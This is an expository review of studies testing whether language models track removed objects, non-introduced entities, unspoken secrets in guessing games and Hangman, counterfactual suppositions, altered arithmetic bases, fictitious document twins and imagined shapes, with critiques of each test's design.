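To study removal, the researchers compared the model's score for an object as the next word with and without a sentence removing that object. Mentioning an object again tends to make it a more likely answer, and the scores of most objects went up. The removed object's score rose much less, so it fell behind the others. This happened even when the question was about a box that the removal hadn't affected.

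The model appears to mark the object itself as removed. The probes found information about the removal at both the object's name and the box number. Erasing this information at the name in the early layers often made the model list the removed object again. Erasing it at the box number had no effect on whether the model listed the object. As with the rhymes in some of Ma and Rui's models, the model did not necessarily use the information that a probe could read.

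In ordinary boxes items, each object exists only once. If the jar leaves Box 2, there is no jar in any other box, so marking it as removed everywhere gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of items in which this no longer works:

- **A removal from the wrong box.** The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. What does Box 3 contain?
- **A duplicate.** There is a pill in Box 0, and a jar and a pill in Box 3. Someone removes the pill from Box 0. What does Box 3 contain?
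- **A reintroduced object.** The apple is in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1. Someone removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. What does Box 0 contain?

Three simple programs show what each item can detect. One repeats the initial description, one lists everything that was ever in the box but leaves out anything removed anywhere, and one tracks each box correctly:

| Item | Repeats the description | Removes everywhere | Tracks each box |
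|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal of the jar from Box 2 | clock, jar (wrong) | clock | clock |
| Removal from the wrong box | hat | nothing (wrong) | hat |
| Duplicate | jar, pill | jar (wrong) | jar, pill |
| Reintroduced object | apple (wrong) | apple (wrong) | apple, peach |

The program that repeats the description passes two of the new items because the box in question never changes. A test also needs items with ordinary removals, which this program would fail.

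Tang and colleagues wrote 300 items of each new kind and counted how often a model left out the object that it should have named:

| Item | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 49% |
| Duplicate | 56% | 27% |
| Reintroduced object | 62% | 1% |

The high rates for removals from the wrong box are the least convincing, because the instruction makes no sense as written. A reader might decide that the box number was a mistake and that the hat should be removed. The duplicates don't have this problem, because the text clearly describes two pills, and removing one leaves the other where it was.

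A model might also fail to name a second object for reasons unrelated to the removal. To check this, Tang and colleagues erased the mark at the object's name in the items each model had got wrong. With the duplicates, this restored the missing pill in 73% of cases for CodeLlama and 74% for Llama, using the layer where it worked best, so the mark probably caused most of these failures. With the reintroduced objects, it worked in only 24% of cases for CodeLlama, which suggests that this model also had trouble with the order of the events.

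Llama-3.1-70B handled the reintroduced objects almost perfectly, so it can't be treating removal as final. Its problem seems narrower: it sometimes fails to distinguish two objects with the same name. Both models are now old, and they answered without writing out any reasoning first. A reasoning model could write down the contents of each box after every change, and these results don't show how often such a model would lose track of the second pill.

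### Things that a sentence never introduces

After "Michael owns a dog", a text can continue with "It follows him everywhere." After "Michael doesn't own a dog", it normally can't, although both sentences contain the words "a dog". Linguists say that the first sentence introduces a discourse entity, something that later sentences can refer to. The second sentence introduces no dog, so there is none to remove. This kind of absence also differs from that of the secret word in a guessing game and from that of an imaginary dog, which a story can introduce and then refer to.

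In *When a Sentence Does Not Introduce a Discourse Entity, Transformer-based Models Still Sometimes Refer to It* (2022), Sebastian Schuster and Tal Linzen tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on this distinction. They measured the probability that the models gave to a continuation that refers to the dog after each kind of sentence. For comparison, they used continuations such as "it's not a big deal", where "it" doesn't refer to a dog. They tested other expressions that can prevent a noun from introducing anything, such as "failed to" and "doubts that".

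The models were somewhat sensitive to these differences. However, a model could do well on such pairs if a negation anywhere in the text made it less likely to refer back to something. Schuster and Linzen therefore also used texts with two nouns, like "Michael owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat." Only a continuation about the dog makes sense here. The negation is present whichever animal the continuation mentions, so the model has to connect it with the right noun. All the models had trouble with these texts, and their performance was inconsistent across expressions.

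Tang and colleagues later found something similar with the boxes. In both tests, a model can register that something is gone or doesn't exist without connecting this to the right thing or place. A test item with only one possible thing or place would not reveal this problem.

Xiaomeng Zhu and Robert Frank followed up on this work with newer models in *LIEDER* (2024). They tested four properties of the things a text refers to: whether they exist, whether there is only one, whether there are several, and whether a phrase introduces a new one. The models were sensitive to all but the last. If Michael owns a dog and Anna owns a dog too, a reader normally assumes there are two dogs, because the second "a dog" introduces another animal. The items with two pills depend on a similar distinction.

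Both studies predate reasoning models and rely on word probabilities, which many commercial models don't reveal. Testers could instead tell a model that Michael owns a dog but no cat, ask what his cat might be called, and count how often the model points out that he doesn't have one. They would also have to ask about the dog, because a model that always said he didn't have the animal would otherwise get a perfect score.

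## Keeping an unspoken choice fixed

Unlike the boxes, the pills and Michael's dog, the answer in a guessing game does not appear anywhere in the text. A user asks a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret, the model replies that it has one, and the user starts guessing. The number is a hidden state, a value that the model must keep fixed across turns although it is not written in the conversation.

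A person who has thought of 7 would say yes to "Is it 7?" and no to any other number, whichever question came first. They also picked 7 freely, so they could have picked 3 in another game that began with the same words. A model might hold a number in this way without having picked it freely, for example if it used 7 in every game. Most disputes about these tests concern this difference between holding a number and picking it freely.

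### The number-guessing test

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a whole number between 1 and n without saying it. After a fixed acknowledgement that the model had thought of one, they asked whether the number was i. They asked only one such question per conversation and ran 200 conversations for each i.

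Let P(i) be the probability that a model picks the number i. If it has a number and answers honestly, it says yes to "Is it i?" only when it has picked i. It picks before it sees the question, so the question can't influence the pick, and the probability of a yes is P(i). Adding up over all the questions gives

P(yes to 1) + … + P(yes to n) = P(1) + … + P(n) = 1

The model doesn't have to pick all numbers equally often. If it picks 7 in 60% of games and 3 in the rest, its probability of answering yes is 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 3, and these still add up to 1.

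With ten numbers, the sums ranged from 0 to 1.195. (One appears as −0.005, which must be an error, since probabilities can't be negative.) Eleven of the 17 models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, had sums below 0.05, so their answer was no for almost every number. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.640. Only Llama 3.1 8B (0.980), the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085) and Llama 3.1 405B (1.195) came near 1.

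A sum near zero is good evidence that a model isn't answering honestly from a fixed number, because a model that did so would say yes to one of the questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models estimate how likely a guess is to be right. With ten numbers, a guess is usually wrong, so "no" is the safer answer. GPT-4o's results partly fit this explanation. Its sum was 2.18 with three numbers and zero with thirty, but it was also zero with two, when a guess is most likely to be right.

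### Why a sum of 1 proves little

Suppose a program hasn't chosen a number and has a 10% chance of saying yes to each guess. With ten possible numbers, its probabilities of saying yes add up to 1. But if a user guessed all ten numbers in one game, the program would say yes exactly once in only 39% of games. It would say no to all ten in 35% of games and yes to more than one in the rest. A test with one question per conversation can't detect this inconsistency.

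A program that says yes to 7 and no to everything else also has a sum of 1 and never contradicts itself. An honest player with a fixed number must satisfy the identity, but satisfying it can't show whether the player picked the number freely, or even whether there is a number.

GPT-4o's near-pass illustrates the problem. It said yes to 7 in 60.5% of conversations, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. Its sum was 1.085, and the difference from 1 could be due to chance. When Huang and colleagues reduced the randomness in its word choice, it said yes to 7 in 89.5% of conversations and to 6 in 8.5%, for a sum of 0.985. This is close to what the program that always uses 7 would do.

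Using the same number every time may be the only consistent way for a model to pass this test. The text before the question is identical in every conversation, so a model with fixed weights computes the same activations each time and can't have thought of 3 in one conversation and 7 in another. If it holds any number, it should say yes to that number every time and never to the others. Probabilities like 0.6 and 0.4 would satisfy the identity, but in a language model they suggest that it hadn't chosen a number before the question was asked.

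### The yes-no game

In Huang and colleagues' second test, the model secretly picks an object, then answers questions in one conversation about how it compares with other objects in volume, length, weight, density or hardness. A trial ends after 250 questions, or as soon as the answers rule out every object, as when the model calls its object heavier than an elephant and later calls it lighter than a cat.

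GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o completed 13.5% of its trials. To find out why it failed in the others, Huang and colleagues gave it the correct rankings of the objects, told it which object it had picked, or did both:

| What GPT-4o received | Trials without a contradiction | Average number of questions before a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
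| Nothing extra | 13.5% | 75 |
| The rankings | 3.0% | 55 |
| The object, named at each step | 21.0% | 68 |
| The object and the rankings | 27.5% | 88 |

They conclude that the main difficulty is keeping the object in mind, but faulty comparison must explain much of the original failure. GPT-4o failed in 79% of trials even when it read the object's name at each step and so had nothing to keep in mind. When it was also given the rankings, it had all the information it needed for each comparison and still failed in 72.5%. Memory matters too, since naming the object raised the success rate from 3.0% to 27.5% when the model had the rankings.

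Small error rates also cause many failures in long games, as they do in long plans. If errors were independent and each one caused a contradiction, completing 27.5% of 250-question games would require 99.5% accuracy per question, and completing 13.5% would require 99.2%. Some answers counted as errors may be correct, because the rankings list plastic as denser than water, although some plastics float.

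A game without contradictions wouldn't prove that the model had picked an object either. A player can answer each question in a way that leaves at least one object possible and choose an object only at the end. The version of Twenty Questions in *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), which the model loses at its first contradiction, can't detect this strategy.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested whether a model keeps an unspoken choice fixed during a guessing game with ten numbers. After each turn, they copied the conversation, asked in the copy which number the model had selected, and continued the game in the original. GPT-4o named a different number from the time before in 43% of turns, with the randomness turned off. Yet it apparently never contradicted itself in the game, so a model can evidently answer consistently without keeping its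 choice fixed. This reading of the game result assumes that lower consistency scores mean fewer violations, which is how Luo and colleagues discuss them, although their formula suggests the reverse.

### A magic trick that a model can fake

For a third test, Huang and colleagues adapted a mathematical magic trick. The model thinks of four numbers, repeats the sequence, and then moves, inserts and removes numbers as instructed until only one remains. Early on, it sets one number aside, and the instructions guarantee that this number equals the last one left. At the end, the model must name both.

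Without written reasoning, no model named matching numbers in more than 26% of trials, and most did so in less than 6%. DeepSeek-R1 named matching numbers in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 145. Huang and colleagues don't conclude that these two models have a hidden memory, because reasoning models can keep track of the numbers in their chain of thought.

They may succeed with even less than that. The model's earlier replies only confirm each step, so a reasoning model could invent four numbers at the end and run through the whole trick then. A program that names any number and repeats it would also pass every time. The test would be more informative if the model had to reveal its original four numbers in one branch and the final number in another, because the two answers would have to agree without the model seeing both.

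### Hangman in several branches

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, combined branching with questions about rival answers. The model hosted a game of Hangman, choosing a secret word and showing where each correctly guessed letter occurred. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they told the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word. They tested five words that fitted the game so far, including the revealed one. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and rejected the other four.

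They compared models that saw only the public conversation with versions that had a private record. One version kept all of its chain of thought from earlier turns. In another, a separate step updated a short set of private notes after each reply. The same researchers also tested a medical version, in which the model plays a patient with a secret illness and answers questions about symptoms. The table shows the share of 50 games that each model passed:

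| Game and information available | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, public conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Hangman, earlier reasoning kept | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Hangman, private notes | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Illness, public conversation only | 2% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| Illness, earlier reasoning kept | 66% | 54% | 16% | 82% |
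| Illness, private notes | 70% | 96% | 18% | 56% |

A program that answered yes in each branch with probability 0.2 would pass 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.8⁴), and no other fixed probability would do better. The Hangman scores without a private record are therefore about what guessing would produce. In Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B often failed by confirming several words, whereas GPT-OSS 20B typically failed by rejecting all of them. Branching after two, six or eight turns instead of four made little difference to GPT-OSS 120B, the only model the researchers tested this way.

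Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve information from conversations, scored at most 14% in Hangman. They recorded the rules and the guessed letters but not the word, since nobody had said it. The private notes worked because they contained the word, usually in under 100 tokens. Keeping the full chain of thought took about ten times as much text.

Even with a private record, Qwen3 32B passed less than a fifth of the illness games. It tended to reveal the illness during the conversation, which counts as a failure whether or not its answers are consistent. Its low score is therefore partly due to revealing the illness rather than forgetting it.

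In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues also tried Hangman in three commercial chat apps. In the first turn, Gemini 3's reasoning summary gave the secret word as "galaxy". When the player guessed A, which occurs twice in "galaxy", the next summary gave the word as "jungle", and the model replied that there was no A. ChatGPT and Claude also played along without showing that they had a word. All three later said they had none, but they had been asked to confess if they couldn't see the word in the conversation. That question practically invited a confession, so the answers are much weaker evidence than Gemini's change of word.

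### The impossibility theorem

Baldelli and colleagues claim to prove that no model can play such games properly from the public conversation alone. To play properly, a player must be consistent, meaning that all its replies are correct for some fixed secret. The secret must also stay open, meaning that the conversation fits at least one other secret until the rules of the game determine which one it is. This second requirement excludes a player that announces its word.

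Suppose that a player has guessed D, A and T, and the board shows `_ _ a _ _ t`. The words "planet" and "peanut" both fit. The proof then runs as follows:

1. The probabilities of the model's possible replies depend only on the public conversation, including the latest question.
2. At least two secrets still fit the conversation. Here they are "planet" and "peanut".
3. Some question has different right answers for the two. "Is there an L?" calls for a yes if the word is "planet" and a no if it is "peanut".
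4. If the secret is "planet", a consistent model must say yes. If the secret is "peanut", it must say no.
5. The conversation is the same in both cases, so by step 1 the model has the same probability of saying yes in both.
6. That probability can't be both 100% and 0%, so the model is inconsistent in at least one of the cases.

Step 4 is the weak point because it treats both cases as possible after the same conversation. That would be correct if someone else drew the word and hid it from the model. But in Hangman the model picks its own word, and the definition of consistency allows that choice to depend on the conversation.

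Suppose a program uses "planet" whenever a game opens with "Let's play Hangman!" and answers every guess correctly for that word. Its replies depend only on the public conversation. They all fit one fixed word, so the program is consistent, and the board leaves "peanut" open as the theorem requires. The program has both properties, so it is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. It would give a wrong answer if the secret were "peanut", but this doesn't matter because the secret is never "peanut" after that opening.

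The proof works if we add the premise that the secret can vary while the public conversation stays the same, as it can when a human player chooses freely. A model that has only the public text can't pick "planet" in one game and "peanut" in another with identical text, and then play both correctly.

This is a much narrower limit than the theorem suggests. Opponents would soon learn to guess the word if a player always chose "planet", but the choice could depend on the whole opening exchange, including the model's first reply. The software picks the words of that reply partly at random, so two games with the same request could begin with "I've got one!" and "Ready when you are!" and lead to different secrets. Ordinary players could not work out the word from the greeting.

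The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a model needs private memory to play Hangman, although the experiments show that the tested models don't play well without it. Each model revealed some words more often than others, and this tendency could serve as a fixed rule. GPT-OSS 120B most often revealed "planet" and GPT-OSS 20B most often revealed "python". But the tendency helps only if the model also uses that word to answer the questions.

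Training might teach a model to do that. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to keep the probabilities of its reported choice close to those it gave at the start. The share of turns in which the reported number changed fell from 37% to 14%. However, the number still changed at least once in 95% of conversations. If their consistency score counts violations, the model's answers in the game also still contradicted its reported number in every conversation.

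### What stored activations and private reasoning carry over

The activations stored for earlier tokens can't hold a freely chosen number, because the software could recompute them from the text. It introduces randomness only when it picks the next token, which then becomes part of the text.

Stored activations may still represent a number. For example, a model that always uses 7 could represent it as soon as the game begins. But the activations add no information beyond what the visible conversation already determines.

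Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested whether two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, keep an unspoken choice fixed. He showed them ten options, told them to choose one secretly, and inserted the reply "DONE" himself. When he later asked for the choice, their probabilities were spread across the ten options. When the instructions specified the secret option, the models gave it a probability of about 99.9%. When he put a model's own choice into the text, the model followed it in about 99% of cases.

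Shkolnikov uses these results to criticise Luo and colleagues, who describe changing answers as a drift in the model's internal beliefs. In his experiments, the answers changed in a similar way when no choice had been made, and hardly ever changed when the text contained one. He concludes that there was no earlier choice to drift away from. His argument from identical texts rules out only a choice specific to one game, since a model could hold the same option in every game. The spread of answers across the ten options makes that unlikely for these two models.

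Step 1 of the proof does not apply if the model's private reasoning stays in its input. Suppose that a model writes "secret word: planet" in its chain of thought in one game and "secret word: peanut" in another, and the software includes this note in the input for the next turn. The user sees the same conversation in both games, but the model receives different inputs. If the software deletes the reasoning after each reply, the model again receives only the public text.

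Huang and colleagues call such a record a bypass, because the model reads the secret instead of holding it in mind. The record makes no difference to someone playing Hangman, but it changes what the test measures. A word in the model's private notes is absent from the conversation but still in the model's input, so a pass shows that the model can follow its own notes.

### What current interfaces keep

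Whether a model can reread its earlier reasoning depends on the interface, and the rules have changed since the Hangman study. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude on Amazon's cloud service, covers models up to Claude Opus 4.5. It says that the interface automatically ignores reasoning from previous turns. According to the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, developers had to send earlier reasoning back only when the model was using tools.

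Newer Claude models can keep an unspoken choice. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a conversation that switches to Claude Fable 5.2 keeps the reasoning of other models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, but the interface drops Fable 5.2's reasoning when the conversation switches from it to another model. A Hangman game that started with Opus 5.5 and continued with Fable 5.2 could therefore keep its secret word, while a game that went the other way would probably lose it.

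According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface can reject a request if a developer edits earlier messages and then sends back the reasoning that followed them. Branching tests should therefore copy the conversation exactly up to the branch and add the new question at the end. Users normally don't see this reasoning, because Anthropic hides its text by default on the newer models.

These rules apply to the developer interface, and a chat app may treat its history differently. Keeping the reasoning also helps only if the model wrote a word down in it. GPT-5.1 showed no reasoning in the 2025 Hangman demonstration, so there may have been nothing to keep. Testers can measure how much the private record contributes by running the same branches with and without it.

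### Evidence from inside the models

Behaviour alone can't show when a model settles on an answer, because the question that reveals the answer also changes the input. Some researchers have therefore looked for commitments in the model's probabilities and activations.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) uses probabilities to define commitment as the first point before the answer appears where the model favours its eventual answer by a sufficient margin and doesn't switch afterwards. If a model writes 30 tokens of explanation and then "yes", but "yes" has been clearly ahead since token 12, the model committed 18 tokens early. A model that had really thought of a number would meet a similar condition before the first question, with one number clearly ahead whatever the user asked next, but Shkolnikov's two models didn't meet it.

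Models seem to settle other things before they write them. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" before it wrote the line ending in that word. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that reasoning models encode decisions before their written reasoning begins, and examines how changing this signal affects the reasoning. But in both cases, the text already present determines the model's activations. The results show that a model can prepare an answer in advance, but not that it can pick a number at random and keep it through a conversation.

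The closest evidence for silently holding something in mind comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers told Claude models to think about a particular thing, such as aquariums, while writing an unrelated sentence. The models' activations represented it more strongly than normal, and more strongly than when they were told not to think about it. Most models represented it more strongly than normal even when told not to think about it, so some of the effect may come from reading the word. The researchers chose the word and put it in the prompt, so the models only had to keep in mind something they could still read.

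Probes for a secret number would need a particularly strict control. If a model nearly always names 7, a probe can predict its answer without using the activations. A similar problem appears in *Before the Choice* (2026), where a model had to choose between two actions. A simple predictor that used features of the text and the model's eventual choice got 19.5% of one set of targets right, while the probe got 2.0%. In exploratory follow-up tests, a probe could decode the continuation the model went on to choose, but found no additional signal for the alternative.

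An intervention would be more convincing. Researchers could look for a representation of 7 when the model claims to have a number, replace it with one of 3, and then ask about both numbers in separate branches. If the model then said yes to 3, no to 7, and no to "Is it greater than 5?", the representation would be functioning as a number kept in mind.

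## Reasoning about counterfactual and imagined things

The secret word in a game of Hangman appears nowhere in the conversation. A counterfactual does appear in the text, but it conflicts with what a model has learned about the world. It is a situation stipulated to differ from how the world is, as in "if cats were vegetarians". To answer questions about such a situation, a model has to do three things:

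- Accept the supposition. In the imagined world, cats don't eat fish.
- Keep everything that the supposition doesn't change. Dogs still eat meat.
- Derive what follows. Families would feed their cats something like cabbages.

A model that still describes the cats as eating fish hasn't applied the supposition. If it describes the dogs as eating cabbages too, it has changed too much. If it describes the cats as eating cabbages but hunting mice for dinner, it has missed a consequence.

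People can disagree about how much else would change if a supposition were true. If cats were vegetarian, for example, their teeth might or might not be different. A fair test must therefore use only consequences that hardly anyone would dispute.

### Vegetarian cats

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "If cats were vegetarians, families would feed cats with" and can choose between "fish" and "cabbages". It can correctly choose "cabbages" without considering a world where cats are vegetarians. The words "vegetarians" and "cabbages" often occur in the same texts, so the first makes the second more likely.

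Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, controlled for this surface pattern by keeping the supposition the same but returning to the real world in the next sentence: "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. In reality, families feed cats with". The right ending is now "fish", although "vegetarians" is still a cue for "cabbages". They took 128 items from an experiment on human readers, generated 10,720 more, and compared the probabilities that five early language models gave to the two endings.

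The table shows how often each model preferred "cabbages", or the equivalent word, in the generated items:

| Model | No first sentence | "Because cats are carnivores" | "If cats were vegetarians" | "If cats were vegetarians", then "In reality" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Right ending* | *fish* | *fish* | *cabbages* | *fish* |
| GPT-2 | 32% | 30% | 54% | 52% |
| BERT | 35% | 14% | 34% | 39% |
| RoBERTa | 47% | 27% | 61% | 57% |
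| MPNet | 37% | 16% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-3 | 15% | 3% | 71% | 28% |

All five models chose "cabbages" more often after the supposition than after the true statement about carnivores. But for four of them, adding "In reality" made little difference, so they seem to have relied mainly on the association with "vegetarians". Only GPT-3 switched back to fish in most cases, and it still preferred cabbages about twice as often as it did without a first sentence. On the original 128 items, its preference fell only from 69% to 56%.

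Li and colleagues then replaced the cats with "pets", so that knowledge about cats couldn't help. The sentence "If the pets were vegetarians, people would love them" implies that the pets are not vegetarians. After this sentence, GPT-3 preferred "fish" as the pets' actual food in 48% of the generated items, compared with 32% after "Because the pets are vegetarians", so it was somewhat sensitive to the grammar. But it preferred fish in 74% of items when given neither sentence. The "if" sentence had made fish less likely despite its meaning, so the word "vegetarians" had more influence than the grammar around it.

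These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, and they don't test whether a model keeps the facts that the supposition doesn't change. The ending "families would feed dogs with" could test this. The association with "vegetarians" would favour cabbages for the dogs too, whereas a model that reasons about the supposition would apply it only to the cats. The items with two pills in different boxes also test this, because the model has to connect a change with the right thing.

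### Addition in base 9

Another approach is to change a rule instead of a fact. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered the conditions of 11 tasks that language models could often do, such as adding numbers and judging chess openings. They argue that a model that has learned a general procedure should do about equally well under the new conditions.

Their simplest example is addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, so that "10" stands for nine. In 35 + 27, the 5 and 7 make twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so one writes 3 and carries 1. Then 3 + 2 + 1 makes 6, so the answer is 63. In base 10 it would be 62. Sums without a carry, such as 31 + 24, can't show which base a model used, because the answer is 55 in both.

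With a prompt to think step by step, GPT-4 solved 98.2% of two-digit sums in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It might have misunderstood the instruction, so Wu and colleagues also asked which number follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 got 90% of these questions right. It had evidently accepted the new base in most cases but often failed to apply it when adding. Its scores also fell in other tasks:

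| Task | Altered condition | Usual score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what a program returns | Positions in a list count from 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% |
| Give the coordinates of objects in a room | East and west change places | 98% | 23% |
| Place the fingers for a guitar chord | The lowest string is tuned down | 43% | 26% |
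| Write code that draws an object | The object must be upside down | 86% | 51% |

Practice seems to explain much of this. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 (60%) and 16 (74%), which programmers use, than in bases 9 or 11 (57%), which are closer to 10. But it can't simply have memorised sums, because there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers and it added such pairs correctly 83% of the time in base 10. It must have had some procedure for addition, but it got only 15% of these sums right in base 9, so the procedure was apparently tied to carrying at ten.

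One reply is that people would also do worse. Most adults have added in base 10 since childhood and would make mistakes in base 9, but those mistakes wouldn't mean they can't add. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse under time pressure, but expect them to manage with enough time to reason and revise. This is a hypothesis, so their results don't show that the drop in performance is specific to language models.

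The altered task may also be harder in itself. Wu and colleagues asked for a particular note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. Musicians often recall the melody in its usual key and then convert the note, which takes an extra step. A lower score would then reflect that step as well as any lack of general skill.

GPT-4's results support part of the reply. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, its score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. The examples may have taught it the procedure or only made it use one it already had, but in either case the original score was a poor measure of what it could do. The remaining gap is small enough to fit the observation that less practice leads to more mistakes.

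### Hidden values and open questions

All of these scores come from 2023 models, which did not write long chains of thought. A reasoning model can write down the carry for each column, so it should have less trouble with an unusual base. More recent studies of reasoning models have mostly changed things other than the rules of arithmetic.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tests models on short programs with a hidden value. For example, a program adds a hidden number to its input, and an input of 3 has produced 10. The model must work out what an input of 5 would have produced. The hidden number must be 7, and changing the input doesn't affect it, so the answer is 12. Each question has a counterpart that reveals the hidden value. On the programming questions, o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect when given the value but scored below 50% on the counterfactual versions. Models without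 long reasoning mostly scored below 10% on counterfactual questions about programs with loops.

Both versions require the model to accept a changed input and work out the result, so the extra difficulty comes from inferring the hidden value from the known result or applying that value to the imagined case. A third version that asks only for the hidden value would test the first step separately.

Outside programs and puzzles, a counterfactual question often has no single right answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models 220 open questions about science, history and society. A typical question is what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The failures included drifting from the premise, so a model can accept a supposition at the start of a long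 answer and lose it later.

The scores are hard to interpret because GPT-5.4 did all the marking. It based half of the score on written criteria for each question, and the other half on breaking the answer down into causal links and judging whether the answer's text supported each one. When the text doesn't support a link, GPT-5.4 may have made a mistake in breaking down the answer. A score of 65 therefore doesn't mean that about a third of the tested model's reasoning was wrong.

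### Real documents and their fictitious twins

The clearest recent evidence on familiarity comes from Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. Then they made ten fictitious versions of each introduction by replacing its people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent by requiring, for example, that the numbers of dead and injured in an accident still add up to the total casualties and that events stay in the same order. The questions and the steps needed to answer them did not change.

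Tests of temporal reasoning and planning use invented names for a similar purpose. MemoReason goes further by pairing each real document with twins that read like ordinary prose, so its invented names are less likely to cause confusion than codes such as E69.

Every one of the nine models did better on the real documents:

| Model | Real documents | Fictitious twins | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
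| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 1.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 1.4 |

These differences are modest, although Claude's error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. The averages also include questions whose answers stay the same in the twins and questions that the document can't answer. On reasoning questions whose answers change with the names and numbers, all nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points.

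More reasoning didn't remove the gap between real and fictitious documents. On reasoning questions, OLMo 3 7B Think, which writes a chain of thought, scored 15 points higher than the version without one for real documents and 12.6 points higher for their fictitious twins. With GPT-OSS 20B, the gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at both medium and high effort, a change too small to rule out chance.

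Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether the models got questions about a twin wrong because they remembered the original. If so, the wrong answer should be the original's answer, but this was true of only 1% to 3% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions. The researchers conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of the errors.

That is a fair conclusion about the errors, but recall may still have raised the scores on the real documents. A twin of the Apollo article names neither the programme nor its astronauts, so it contains few cues to the original answer. A model could have answered from memory on the real article and then made ordinary reading mistakes on the twin, which would also produce a low rate of copied answers.

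Documents with only some details replaced would be a better test for recalled answers, because the remaining names could prompt a model to recall the real facts. Tighidet and colleagues tested such mixtures, but they report accuracy rather than copied answers. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as the documents became wholly fictitious.

A half-replaced document makes false claims about familiar things, as the counterfactual "if cats were vegetarians" does, whereas a wholly fictitious one describes unfamiliar things. The dip for half-replaced documents suggests that setting known facts aside is harder for these models than reasoning about something new.

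### An umbrella made of letters

In the tests so far, the text describes the imagined situation and the model has to work out its consequences. In 1989 the psychologists Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah published a task in which people build a shape in the mind and then recognise it. One item goes roughly as follows:

1. Imagine a capital D.
2. Turn it 90 degrees to the left.
3. Attach a capital J to the bottom, in the centre.

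The D has become a dome and the J a hooked handle, so the result looks like an umbrella. The instructions don't mention umbrellas, and the shape should be unrecognisable until the last step. Many psychologists have taken success on this task as evidence that people form something like a picture and inspect it.

McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, adapted the task to language models. They reworded 12 of the original items and wrote 48 new ones, so that models couldn't rely on having seen the published answers. Some of the new items are odd, such as a computer mouse made from an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D. For comparison, 100 adults each did 15 items. They heard recorded instructions, which they could replay, and were not allowed to draw.

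Several answers can fit the same shape. For example, two circles side by side with a third on top and a "v" underneath might be balloons, flowers or an ice cream. McCarty and Morales therefore had 376 other people rate how well each answer described a drawing of the shape, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). These ratings made up half of each score. The two researchers' own ratings made up the other half, because the other raters gave high marks to answers that merely repeated the letters.

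| Test-taker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, generating an image at each step | 2.77 |
| o4-mini | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

McCarty and Morales report that the top four models beat the human average. The evidence is strong for all but o3, whose result (p = 0.0067) doesn't meet the study's threshold for significance (p < 0.0028). The threshold is stricter than usual because the study tested many models.

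The comparison with people is also uneven. The written instructions stay in a model's input, and a reasoning model can note the shape after each step, whereas the human participants had to hold everything in mind. With pencil and paper, some of them might have beaten Gemini, so its lead doesn't show that it imagines shapes better than people do.

People also gave 54 answers that amounted to "I don't know", whereas the models always named something. These answers can't explain Gemini's lead, because even if all 54 received the lowest score, replacing them with average answers would raise the human average by less than 0.1.

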